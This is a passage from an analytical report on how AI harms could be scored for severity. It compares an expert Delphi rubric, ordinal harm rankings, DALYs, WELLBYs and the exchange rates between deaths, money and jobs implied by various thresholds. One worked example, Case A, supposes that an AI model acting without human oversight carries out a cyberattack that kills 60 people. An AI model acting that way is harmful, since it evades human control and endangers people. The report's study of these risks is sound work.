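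The second explanation is plausible because the rubric has no column for lost skill, judgment or independence. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described it as a loss of critical judgment that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". To rate that loss, an expert would have to translate it into deaths, dollars or one of the other columns. An expert who rated the severity of overreliance did this, citing lawyers who had filed court documents with invented citations and estimating the cost at $10,000 for a single case. That estimate barely reaches level 2, and it covers one mistake, not the effect of a profession gradually losing the habit of checking.

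But the study cannot separate the two explanations. To do so, researchers would need to ask the same experts both questions about every risk, ideally using a rubric with a column for human judgment.

### Anchors that don't match

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at one level of their rubric may not be equally severe. For example, authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million at its level. If so, the rubric understates the worst political outcomes by a factor of about 100. Lower on the scale, it could instead overstate societal harm, since some raters might consider widespread misinformation less serious than a severe injury.

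The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, partly because cybercrime already costs more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the task harder for experts without improving the results enough to justify it.

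They also suspect that people can picture the thresholds more easily for security harms than for gradual social and economic change. For an expert, it is easier to imagine an attack that shuts down several countries' power grids than a small yearly decline in job quality adding up to a particular level by 2030. This may have lowered estimates for slow harms, although the study did not test the effect.

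Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. This could reduce accidental mismatches, such as the one between minor financial losses and election interference. It would not remove disagreements about values, because people who understand two outcomes equally well can still disagree about which is worse.

### Ranking harms by order alone

A mean severity score also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so the step from minor to serious injuries counts the same as the step from mass casualties to a threat to human existence. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by using ordinal data, which gives an order but no distances. Annotators may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than an inconvenience, even if they can't agree on how much worse.

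Their method ranks types of harm according to the groups of people affected:

1. Experts read incident reports and record each type of harm and whom it affected, such as users, workers or the general public. The study used 816 of these annotations from the AIAAIC repository.
2. The researchers put the groups in order, from the least to the most severely harmed.
3. For each type of harm, they calculate what share of the annotations concerns each group.
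4. They plot the running total of these shares against the groups' ranks. The area under the curve is the AIH score, which runs from 0 to 1.

If each annotation concerns one group and straight lines connect the points, the area is

AIH = Σ fⱼ (j − ½) / M

where M is the number of groups, j is a group's rank and fⱼ is its share of the annotations. Suppose there are three groups, with 20% of the annotations for the lowest, 30% for the middle and 50% for the highest. The score is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5) / 3, or 0.6.

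Political and physical harms ranked highest, and the rankings stayed fairly stable when Vei and colleagues changed the order of the groups or added errors to the annotations. A societal harm, such as harm to an election, can therefore rank near the top without being converted into deaths or dollars.

The method removes less of the problem than it seems to, because its formula uses the average rank and treats each step between ranks as equal. With three groups, a harm that falls entirely on the middle group scores 0.5, as does a harm split evenly between the lowest and highest groups. If the highest group suffers ten times as much as the middle one, the second harm is much worse despite having the same score.

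The method also counts annotations rather than people, so an incident that hurts ten workers has as much influence as one that hurts ten million. Gaps in the incident data affect its results too. It ranks types of harm without assigning severity levels, so a regulator could use it to decide which type to investigate first, but not whether any type is severe.

### The four cases on the rubric

The table shows how the four test cases might score on the Delphi rubric, based on the total harm in each case. These scores are judgments about wording, and other raters could reasonably choose differently.

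| Case | Closest column | Level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | Property damage | 4 | The deaths alone reach only level 3 |
| B: lost jobs | Financial loss | None, or 5 if average losses reach $100,000 | No column for employment |
| C: worse judgment of news | Harmful content | Anywhere from 2 to 4 | No column for people's ability to judge |
| D: weaker courts and press | Democratic norms | 3 or 4 | Unclear when weakened institutions have broken down |

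In Case A, the 60 deaths are level 3 and the $2 billion of property damage is level 4. Because the instruction is to use the highest level, the attack is rated severe based on the property damage rather than the deaths.

Case B falls into the gap in the financial column if the average loss is between $10,000 and $100,000, a range that includes most ordinary salaries. At $100,000, the layoffs would meet the dollar threshold for the catastrophic level but not its description, which is economic collapse. Job losses of this size would be painful for the United States but would not collapse its economy. An employment column would avoid the need to convert job losses into money, and at least one other AI scale sets levels by the number of jobs lost.

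Case C doesn't fit any column well. If somebody had flooded the country with false stories, it would be level 4 in the harmful content column, as nationwide disinformation. If the decline came from ordinary chatbot mistakes and people's growing habit of not checking, a rater might find only false stories that affected thousands, which is level 2. Level 5 would be too high because most people can still recognize true news. The tracker's epistemic harm category is closer to the subject, but it applies to single incidents, and Case C doesn't contain one.

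Case D fits the democracy column better than anything in the company policies. It is level 3 if the country's institutions are weaker but still work, and level 4 if they have broken down and an authoritarian government has taken over. It could also reach level 4 in the human and civil rights column if millions of people lost the right to a fair trial. Raters would still have to judge the eight years as a whole.

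If Case D reaches level 4, it ties with the cyberattack. Under Mylius's rule, the tie does not imply that the two harms are comparable, because their levels come from different columns. Under the Delphi instructions, both cases would count toward the same "severe" total, as if $2 billion of damage and the end of a country's democracy were comparable losses.

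## Health burden measures and what they leave out

Public health researchers already score the diffuse harm of air pollution, which comes from many sources and does its damage over decades. Its victims usually can't be named, because doctors can rarely tell which heart patients would have lived longer in cleaner air. Yet the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide.

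Researchers reach such figures by estimating how many people would have died if everyone had breathed clean air, then subtracting that from the number who did die. The method requires no incident or identifiable victim, which makes it the closest working model for scoring diffuse harm from AI. But air pollution is easier to measure than many societal harms because its damage ends in illness and death, which have a unit of measurement.

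### Years of life and years of health

That unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, either because someone died early or because they lived in poor health:

DALYs = YLL + YLD

Researchers calculate years of life lost (YLL) by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age, using the same standard life expectancy for every country. They calculate years lived with disability (YLD) by multiplying the number of people who have each condition in a given year by that condition's disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

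If 1,000 people die with 30 years of life ahead of them, the loss is 30,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the same as if 100,000 people spend a year with a condition that has a disability weight of 0.3. A moderate harm to many people can therefore equal a large harm to fewer people, which is not possible on any scale that rates incidents one at a time.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which has more than 14,000 collaborators, is the main user of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). In the latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, 1.81 billion to early death and 990 million to poor health. Low back pain, which almost never kills, accounted for 70 million.

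The estimate for poor health is much less certain than the one for early death. Its 95% uncertainty interval runs from 756 million to 1.28 billion, while the interval for years of life lost runs only from 1.78 to 1.84 billion. Deaths are easier to count than conditions such as headaches, and counting them doesn't require disability weights.

### Disability weights

Since its 2010 edition, the study has taken its weights from large surveys of the public. An interviewer reads out short descriptions of two people, perhaps one who has lost a leg and one who has frequent severe headaches, and asks which is healthier, so the respondent never has to give a number.

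Statisticians infer the distances between conditions from how much people disagree. They infer that two conditions are far apart if 95% of respondents think the first person is healthier, and close together if the answers split evenly. This gives the order of the conditions and the gaps between them, but doesn't show where death belongs. Researchers therefore also ask whether preventing 1,000 deaths does more good than saving some larger number of people from a lifelong illness. The answers let them place the conditions on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death).

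Critics have objected to several parts of this procedure:

- The weights depend on the wording of the descriptions and on who answers. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 when small panels of health experts set the weights, and about 0.2 after the 2010 surveys. Being blind had not become three times easier.
- Each condition has the same weight everywhere. Losing a leg counts equally in a city with ramps and elevators and in a mountain village without roads.
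- The question is about health, so respondents may leave out stigma, poverty and loneliness, which can do more to spoil a disabled person's life than the condition itself.
- Keeping a disabled person alive avoids fewer DALYs than keeping a healthy person alive, because each extra year brings some disability with it. Many people find this discriminatory.

Defenders reply that disability weights measure loss of health, not a person's worth. That is a fair description of their purpose, but it doesn't help much if a health ministry uses DALYs to decide whom to treat.

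Editions of the Global Burden of Disease study before 2010 gave more weight to a year of young adulthood than to a year of infancy or old age, and less weight to years further in the future. The study has since dropped both rules. A burden metric for AI harm would require similar choices, which its users would probably dispute for years.

### From exposure to attributable burden

DALYs measure how much health people lose but not why they lose it. To estimate the share due to a particular cause, the study uses a method called comparative risk assessment. For air pollution, it works like this:

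1. **Measure exposure.** Researchers combine satellite data with geospatial models to estimate how much fine-particle pollution people breathe. The average in 2023 ranged from under 5 micrograms per cubic meter in Finland to 108 in Qatar.
2. **Choose a baseline.** They pick the exposure that would do the least harm and is at least theoretically possible. For smoking this is zero. For fine particles it is a few micrograms, since no inhabited place has perfectly clean air.
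3. **Find the relative risk.** Studies that follow people for years show how much more often a disease strikes those with higher exposure. A relative risk of 1.5 means that it strikes one and a half times as often as at the baseline.
4. **Calculate the attributable fraction.** This is the share of the disease that would disappear if everyone's exposure fell to the baseline.
5. **Multiply by the total burden.** The attributable fraction times the DALYs from that disease gives the DALYs due to air pollution. Researchers then add up the results for all the diseases it causes.

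The fourth step needs only a short formula. If R is the average relative risk across the whole population, exposed or not, then

attributable fraction = (R − 1) / R

If R is 1.25, there are 125 cases for every 100 that would have occurred at the baseline. The extra 25 are a fifth of the total, so the attributable fraction is 20%.

The Health Effects Institute reports what share of deaths from several diseases is due to air pollution. Applying the formula in reverse to each share gives a rough estimate of how much current air pollution raises the risk of dying from that disease.

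| Disease | Share of deaths due to air pollution | Implied average relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1 in 2 | 2.0 |
| Dementia | More than 1 in 4 | More than 1.3 |
| Heart disease | 1 in 4 | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | Nearly 1 in 6 | 1.2 |

Ischemic heart disease, the most common kind of heart disease, caused 193 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) worldwide in 2023. Applying air pollution's one-quarter share of heart disease deaths to that figure gives about 48 million DALYs, though its share of DALYs may differ somewhat. Across all diseases, the Health Effects Institute attributes 232 million lost years of healthy life to air pollution. Hay and colleagues attribute 8.2% of all DALYs, or about 230 million, to particle pollution alone.

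The method copes well with harms that have several causes because nobody has to decide which was the real one. Outdoor particles account for 4.9 million deaths, household smoke for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. The drawback is that readers can't simply add the figures for different causes together. Here the sum exceeds the total of 7.9 million because some deaths could have been prevented by removing any one of several pollutants, and these deaths are counted under each.

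The totals also depend on which diseases researchers have linked to a cause. The latest edition included dementia in the air pollution estimate for the first time, which accounts for 626,000 of the deaths. Those deaths would have occurred even if researchers hadn't found the link, but the estimate would have left them out. *Global, Regional, and National Burden Attributed to Particulate Matter Pollution, 1990–2021* cites an older World Health Organization estimate of 6.7 million air pollution deaths a year. The newer estimate is 7.9 million, and even after decades of research, its uncertainty interval is 6.4 to 9.4 million.

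Relative risks are the weakest part of most such estimates because people who breathe dirty air, for example, may also be poorer or smoke more. For many of the links they study, Hay and colleagues therefore calculate a cautious estimate of the relative risk, using the end of the plausible range closest to no effect. They convert the result into a rating of one to five stars for the strength of the evidence. A scale for AI harms could copy this to distinguish large but poorly supported estimates from large and well-supported ones.

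### Case A in DALYs

Case A, the cyberattack that kills 60 people, is easy to convert to DALYs once we assume the victims' ages. If each victim lost 40 years, as people who die in middle age typically do, the attack causes a loss of 2,400 DALYs. If the victims were elderly hospital patients who each lost ten years, the total is 600. The $2 billion of property damage adds nothing, because DALYs measure only health.

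At the 2023 rate, the world loses 2,400 DALYs to air pollution about every five and a half minutes. Governments still have reason to take cyberattacks seriously, because an attack by an AI model acting without human oversight would be a warning of worse attacks to come, and 60 deaths in one day can frighten a whole country. A severity scale meant to reflect that warning and fear has to score them separately, since the DALY total is the same whether the deaths happen together or decades apart.

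### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Many diffuse harms make people's lives worse without making them ill. British officials have a measure for this, the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. It is based on the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is a change of one point for one person for one year.

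HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low figure comes from the government's existing value for a year of good health, and the high figure from research on how income affects life satisfaction. The consultancy State of Life's *Social impact made simpler* (2024) puts the central value at £15,300 after adjusting for inflation.

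The Treasury cites research in which people who went from moderate to mild loneliness gained about 0.7 points of life satisfaction. At £13,000 a point, that is worth £9,100 a year for each person. If an AI companion app moved a million people from mild to moderate loneliness for a year, the loss would be 700,000 WELLBYs. The guidance's example value for becoming unemployed is lower, at £5,980 a year.

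The Treasury prefers to measure illness in DALYs, or in the similar quality-adjusted life year, wherever there is direct evidence. It warns that adding WELLBYs risks counting the same harm twice, because sick people also report lower life satisfaction.

The two measures can be roughly compared. In slides for the New Zealand Treasury, Frijters and Krekel (2022) put a very healthy person's life satisfaction at about 8 and the level at which people are indifferent between living and not living at around 2. The British Treasury uses 1 for the indifference level. A year of good health is therefore worth six or seven WELLBYs, and the 2,400 years lost in Case A amount to between 14,400 and 16,800 WELLBYs, not counting the grief of the victims' families.

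If AI lowered average life satisfaction by a hundredth of a point in a country with 50 million adults, the loss would be 500,000 WELLBYs a year, about 30 times the loss from the cyberattack. This drop would be hard to detect even by surveying 100,000 people each year, because the margin of error on the year-to-year change would be nearly two hundredths of a point if answers varied by a typical amount. A diffuse harm can therefore be far worse than Case A and still be too small per person to detect this way.

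One objection to the WELLBY, especially important for slow harm, is that people adapt. Someone who loses their privacy may be upset for a year and then get used to it, and the survey then records no further loss. Adaptation varies by harm. The Treasury reports that people do not adapt to unemployment, and it assumes, without direct evidence, that they don't adapt to loneliness either. When people do adapt, it is hard to know whether the harm has ended or they have merely stopped expecting better.

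The other objection is that points on the scale may not be comparable. A fall from 8 to 7 may be milder than a fall from 3 to 2, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. The Treasury's formula for converting answers between scales assumes all steps are equal. This may not matter much for a sudden event, because the same people use the scale in much the same way before and after. But over eight or ten years, their idea of a good life could change. If everyone's expectations fell as fast as their circumstances, average satisfaction would stay flat while life got worse.

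The WELLBY is also much newer to government than the DALY. A year before the guidance came out, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) described the use of wellbeing evidence in policy appraisal as "still experimental and immature". In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor whether she planned to update the guidance. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reports that she did not commit to an update, but said the Treasury's main appraisal manual, the Green Book, had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing in February.

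### Proposals to measure AI this way

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the DALYs or WELLBYs lost to AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, proposing to study AI as epidemiologists study air pollution. It distinguishes personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, from ambient exposure, such as having an algorithm decide your insurance claim. A person who never uses AI can still have substantial ambient exposure.

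They argue that existing experiments are too short and narrow to show the effects of years of exposure. They compare testing how one AI-written argument changes people's attitudes to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

Each step of the air pollution method is harder to apply to AI. Surveys can measure personal exposure. In one used by Parikh and colleagues, 57% of American adults reported some personal use of generative AI. But nothing measures ambient exposure the way monitors measure air pollution. The baseline is also uncertain, because AI can improve health as well as damage it. If moderate use turned out to be the least harmful exposure, comparing everyone with a world without AI would give the wrong answer.

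The biggest gap is the lack of relative risk estimates. Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would follow teenagers with no history of depression, track their chatbot use for 12 months, and count how many become depressed. They expect difficulties because teenagers already prone to depression may seek out chatbots, chatbot use may replace activities that were good or bad for them, and the company may change the model during the study.

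Suppose researchers overcame these problems and found that regular chatbot use raised the risk of depression by 10%, and that a tenth of the world's population were regular users. Both numbers are invented. The average relative risk would be 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.01, and the attributable fraction about 1%. The world lost 56 million years of healthy life (DALYs) to depressive disorders in 2023, so chatbots would account for around 550,000 DALYs a year, about 230 times as many as Case A. If regular use instead lowered the risk by 5%, the world would gain about 280,000. A modest change in one unmeasured number would therefore turn a large estimated harm into a large estimated benefit.

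Trends alone can't show how much of a health burden AI caused, so the relative risk is still needed. Hay and colleagues found that the age-adjusted rate of DALYs from anxiety disorders rose by 63% between 2010 and 2023. Chatbots became popular only at the end of that period, so they can't explain most of the rise.

Incident reports also can't replace a measure of health burden. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the number of reports depends on how many people use AI and how readily they report problems, as well as on how often it harms them. The framework estimates trends in harm and exposure separately, with conversational AI and self-harm as its worked example. This could show whether a problem is getting worse per user, but it doesn't estimate the total burden.

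*IEEE 7010* (2020) is an older engineering standard for assessing how the AI systems that organizations design, buy or deploy affect people's wellbeing. It is meant mainly to help those organizations improve their products, whereas a severity scale has to compare harms from different sources.

### Harm that belongs to no one person

DALYs and WELLBYs both add up effects on individuals, counting years of each person's health or points of each person's satisfaction, even when nobody knows who those people are. Damage to a court or a free press can't be divided among individuals in this way. In Case D, a country's courts and press lose their independence. Most citizens never go to trial or speak to a reporter, so they have lost a protection they may never need, and losing it does not immediately make them sicker.

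DALYs leave out the collective side of public health. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists the deterioration of a person's health as a physical harm and damage to public health as a societal one. If people stopped believing their national health agency, the DALY count would not change until someone got sick as a result.

The WELLBY does slightly better, since the Treasury lists trust in institutions and the ability to influence decisions among the things that affect wellbeing. But like the Swiss indicator for public confidence, it captures a loss of institutions only if people notice the loss and are bothered by it.

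A complete count of the harm that weak courts do to individuals would require a forecast of everything that happens to people because their courts are weak, perhaps over several decades. In principle, that count would capture everything that matters about courts if they matter only because of what they do for people. Some philosophers would disagree that they do, because they think a rigged trial is wrong even if it makes nobody less happy.

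Discounting is a fairly small part of that problem. The Treasury reduces the value of future wellbeing by 1.5% a year for the first 30 years, so a WELLBY lost 30 years from now counts for 64% of one lost today. It is harder to estimate how many WELLBYs will be lost. Researchers can link smoking to cancers that appear decades later because they have followed large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. They can't study the loss of a country's courts as easily, because there are only about 200 countries, those countries differ in many ways, and researchers can't assign some of them to lose their courts.

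Political collapse sometimes shows up in health statistics, but late. In the Global Burden of Disease figures, DALYs from injuries jump in 1994, largely because of the deaths and wounds from the genocide in Rwanda. The radio propaganda that helped prepare the way for the genocide would have added almost nothing to the count, so an official who watched only DALYs would have had no warning.

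## Exchange rates between deaths, money and societal harm

A severity scale that covers both deaths and the loss of a free press has to weigh one against the other, even though no health measure can compare them. If its "severe" level begins at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, its users treat one death as roughly equal to $10 million. If the same level begins at the loss of independent courts, they treat that loss as roughly equal to 100 deaths.

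These exchange rates exist even if nobody chose them on purpose. Working them out shows which ones are hard to defend.

### A table with deaths, dollars and jobs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a severity table whose exchange rates are unusually easy to find. The paper adapts a method that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. Assessors score a whole pathway, from an AI system's abilities to the final harm. The pathway can include "small harms accumulating over time", so a slow harm can get a score without a triggering incident.

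The table has six levels, each starting at the numbers below. The last two columns divide each level's damage and job losses by its deaths, and are not in the original.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Dollars per death | Unemployed people per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2: tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million | 300 |
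| 3: severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million | 286 |
| 4: devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million | 300 |
| 5: extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million | 0.004 |
| 6: globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | $800,000 | No number |

Wisakanto and colleagues started with the deaths. They set the upper limit of each level by multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on). If F(k) is the kth number in the sequence, then

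upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

- Level 1 ends at 21 deaths.
- Level 2 ends at 21 × 34, or 714.
- Level 3 ends at 714 × 55, or 39,270.
- Level 4 ends at 39,270 × 89, or about 3.5 million.
- Level 5 ends at about 3.5 million × 144, or 503 million.

After rounding, each upper limit is the start of the next level. One more step would put the limit at 117 billion deaths, about 14 times the world's population, so the top level needs no upper limit.

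The levels get wider as they rise, which the researchers think suits AI because its effects can cascade from a local incident to a global threat. They chose the sequence's starting point because it gave practical levels, not because of data on AI.

They then translated the deaths into what they call "isolevels" for other kinds of harm, so entries at the same level are meant to be about equally severe. At the first three levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage or about 300 people out of work for a year, which makes one person's lost year of work equivalent to about $33,000 of damage.

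Other rows use descriptions instead of numbers, but they also imply exchange rates. The examples of level 4 include the Iraq War and Brexit. Brexit therefore counts as at least as bad as 40,000 deaths, which many British voters would dispute.

### Two likely misprints and a real limit

The $40 billion at level 4 is probably missing a zero, because 40,000 deaths at $10 million each correspond to $400 billion. With $400 billion, the damage would grow by the same factors as the deaths from each level to the next, up to level 5. As printed, it grows less than sixfold from level 3 to level 4 and 875-fold from level 4 to level 5.

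Elsewhere in the paper, Wisakanto and colleagues give $500 billion of losses as an example of level 4, which fits either threshold. But their other dollar examples, a $20 million theft at level 1 and a $500 million scam at level 2, are close to the bottom of their levels. The $500 billion example would be too if level 4 began at $400 billion.

The 15,000 unemployed people at level 5 must be a mistake, because level 3 already requires 200,000. At 300 unemployed people per death, the entry should be about one billion. Under the printed number, the closure of a few large factories would rate as "extreme", the level that has the Second World War as an example. The table is part of a spreadsheet tool that its website, PRA for AI, describes as an alpha release, and both entries would be easy to correct.

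The break at level 6 is different because it can't be corrected. At the usual rates, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5,000 trillion and 150 billion unemployed people. The world has about eight billion people, and everything they own is worth far less than $5,000 trillion. The researchers therefore stopped at $400 trillion and replaced the number of jobs with a description.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of human extinction by averaging the total wealth of the world with $600 trillion, a figure the legal scholar Richard Posner calculated by valuing each life at only $50,000. Neither figure is a good measure of what extinction would cost, since there would be nobody left to own anything. A scale that converts everything to dollars will therefore undervalue lives most in the worst disasters.

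### Dollars per death in other thresholds

The same division works for any threshold that pairs deaths with money, though none of the sources for the thresholds below presents the result as an exchange rate.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Thousands", taken as 2,000 | "Hundreds of billions", taken as $200 billion | $100 million |
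| Delphi rubric, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI's rate could be from about $22 million per death (if 9,000 deaths are equated with $200 billion) to $450 million per death (if 2,000 deaths are equated with $900 billion). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded company policies, calls OpenAI's definition "still vague".

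The Delphi rubric's rate depends on which end of the range one uses. Saeri and colleagues' upper figure of $10 trillion equals $10 million per death, the same as in the six-level table. The low rate therefore comes from a very wide top level, and probably not from a belief that lives are worth little.

A law that applies to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage makes either one sufficient for action, but legislators may still think one is much worse than the other. A severity scale is stronger evidence that two harms at the same level were considered equally bad, because its levels are supposed to show how bad each harm is.

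### Cases A and B on the six levels

In Case A, a cyberattack kills 60 people and does $2 billion of damage. Both figures fall in level 2. At $10 million per death, the total harm is $2.6 billion, equivalent to 260 deaths, which is still level 2.

In Case B, a million people lose their jobs for a year, which is level 3. At 300 people per death, the layoffs are equivalent to about 3,300 deaths, or $33 billion, so they count as about 13 times as bad as the attack. California's law gives the opposite result, because it covers the attack but not the layoffs.

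The ranking depends on how many lost years of work are counted as equal to one death, but it holds under fairly large changes to that rate. The layoffs would drop to level 2 if the rate were above about 1,430 years, and the attack would become the worse harm above about 3,850. The British Treasury's example value for unemployment, £5,980 a year, implies a rate of about 1,250 years if a death is valued at $10 million. At that rate, the layoffs stay narrowly within level 3.

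No row directly covers Case C or Case D. The closest example for Case C, in which people get worse at recognizing true news, is "knowledge collapse" in "a group of notable size", which the researchers put at level 2. Case D, in which courts and the press lose their independence, might fit the row for social disruption, but that row describes riots and martial law rather than a loss of fair trials without unrest.

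### The value of a statistical life

A threshold involves value judgments even if it covers only one kind of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of reducing a risk, and how to deal with uncertainty. A scale that covers several kinds of harm also needs an exchange rate between them.

Governments usually convert between deaths and money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. U.S. Coast Guard guidance uses the example of a person paying $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each paid that much, they would prevent one death on average for a total of $13.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and almost nobody would agree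 to die for that amount.

The $10 million in the six-level table is close to official American values, which gives it some support, but those values change. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives a starting value of $2.5 million in 1993, less than a fifth of the Coast Guard's figure. Prices only roughly doubled in between. Part of the remaining increase comes from rising incomes, which the department also adjusts for, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*.

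Officials also disagree about whether every life should have the same value. In 2024 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance in February, citing weak methods, the risk of lawsuits and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits".

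An agency can also decline to use an exchange rate. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on better health when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the agency had previously valued a life at about $11.7 million, and it said it made the change because the health benefits are too uncertain to quantify. The agency still counts the costs to industry in dollars, so leaving out the value of health did not make the comparison neutral.

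Insurance offers another way to price disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could work well for Case A but would work badly for Case D, since nobody sells insurance against the loss of independent courts.

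### Surveys about societal harm

Researchers could instead ask people what they would pay to avoid a societal harm. If each of a country's 50 million adults would pay $40 to reduce the chance of Case D by one percentage point, together they would pay $2 billion. This implies that avoiding Case D for certain is worth 100 times that, or $200 billion, which equals 20,000 deaths at $10 million each. The missing zero affects how this loss is scored, because $200 billion is level 4 on the table as printed but level 3 if level 4 really begins at $400 billion.

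Such answers deserve less trust than estimates of the value of a statistical life. People regularly pay for safer cars or accept higher wages for dangerous jobs, so researchers can compare their survey answers with their actual choices. Researchers can't do this for independent courts, because nobody buys them. In surveys about public goods such as wildlife, people often offer about the same amount to protect a little as to protect a lot, which suggests that they are expressing support for a cause rather than stating a price. Rich people can also offer more than poor people, though they don't have a greater claim to a fair trial.

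It is also problematic to value a disaster by multiplying up what people would pay to reduce a small risk of it. Someone may pay $40 to make a disaster slightly less likely without believing that any sum would make up for the disaster itself.

### Swing weights

Multi-criteria analysis compares harms without putting a price on them. A panel scores each harm on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and adds the weighted scores. Asking people whether lives matter more than jobs helps set the weights only if they know how many of each are at stake.

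Swing weighting includes the amounts. The panel imagines a world in which every criterion is at its worst and decides which one it would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and the panel scores the others in comparison with it. An invented panel might choose these weights:

| Swing from worst to best | Points |
|---|---|
| From courts and press without independence to full independence | 100 |
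| From 1,000 deaths to none | 80 |
| From 2 million people out of work for a year to none | 40 |
| From $10 billion of property damage to none | 20 |

Case A has 6% of the deaths and 20% of the damage, so it scores 0.06 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 8.8 points. Case B has half the job losses and scores 20. Case D scores up to 100, depending on how much independence the courts and press lose.

These weights still imply exchange rates, in this case treating one death as equal to 4,000 lost years of work or $40 million. Their advantage is that a known group chose the weights while looking at the amounts. If someone extended the range of deaths from 1,000 to 10,000 but kept the 80 points, each death would count for a tenth as much. Panels therefore have to set new weights whenever the ranges change.

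The simple sum also assumes that how bad one harm is doesn't depend on the others. Losing a job may be worse in a country where the courts no longer enforce employment law, and adding the points would leave out that extra harm.

eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, considers multi-attribute utility theory, the formal version of this approach, better founded than most scoring methods because it rests on logical axioms. The post also defends simple weighted scores if people check their predictions against reality. That check is possible for a forecast of job losses, but not for the 100 points given to independent courts, because those points express a value.

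### Values that may not be comparable

Some philosophers think certain values have no exchange rate. Suppose someone can't decide whether Case D is worse than 10,000 deaths. If the two were equally bad, 10,001 deaths would be worse than Case D. But most people would still be undecided at 10,001, which suggests that they don't regard the two as equal and may have no precise rate to discover.

Governments can choose how to divide a budget between courts and hospitals without revealing an exchange rate between such values. People often reply that these choices trade one value against the other, but a parliament may simply vote, and next year's parliament may vote differently, without either having measured anything incorrectly.

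The objection is strongest against precise totals. Almost everyone would agree that losing a country's courts is worse than a single broken leg and less bad than the death of everyone in the country. Between those extremes, a wide range may be the most anyone can defend. A rough rate is often enough for the six-level table because its levels are so wide, as in Case B. Rough rates are a weaker answer to people who regard a fair trial as a right that no amount of money or safety can offset. A framework can accommodate that view by setting a separate limit on damage to courts that gains elsewhere cannot offset.

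### Arithmetic with levels

Multiplying levels, like averaging them, can mislead because the steps between levels are not equal. *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, from the US technology policy group SCSP, includes an option to score severity and likelihood on a rating scale and multiply the two scores.

Suppose one harm scores 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and another scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 8 and 9, so the second harm ranks higher. But if the severity scores corresponded to the death thresholds in the six-level table, and each step in likelihood were a factor of ten, the first harm would have almost six times as many expected deaths.

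A risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity, has a related weakness. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When severe hazards are rare and mild ones are frequent, following the matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

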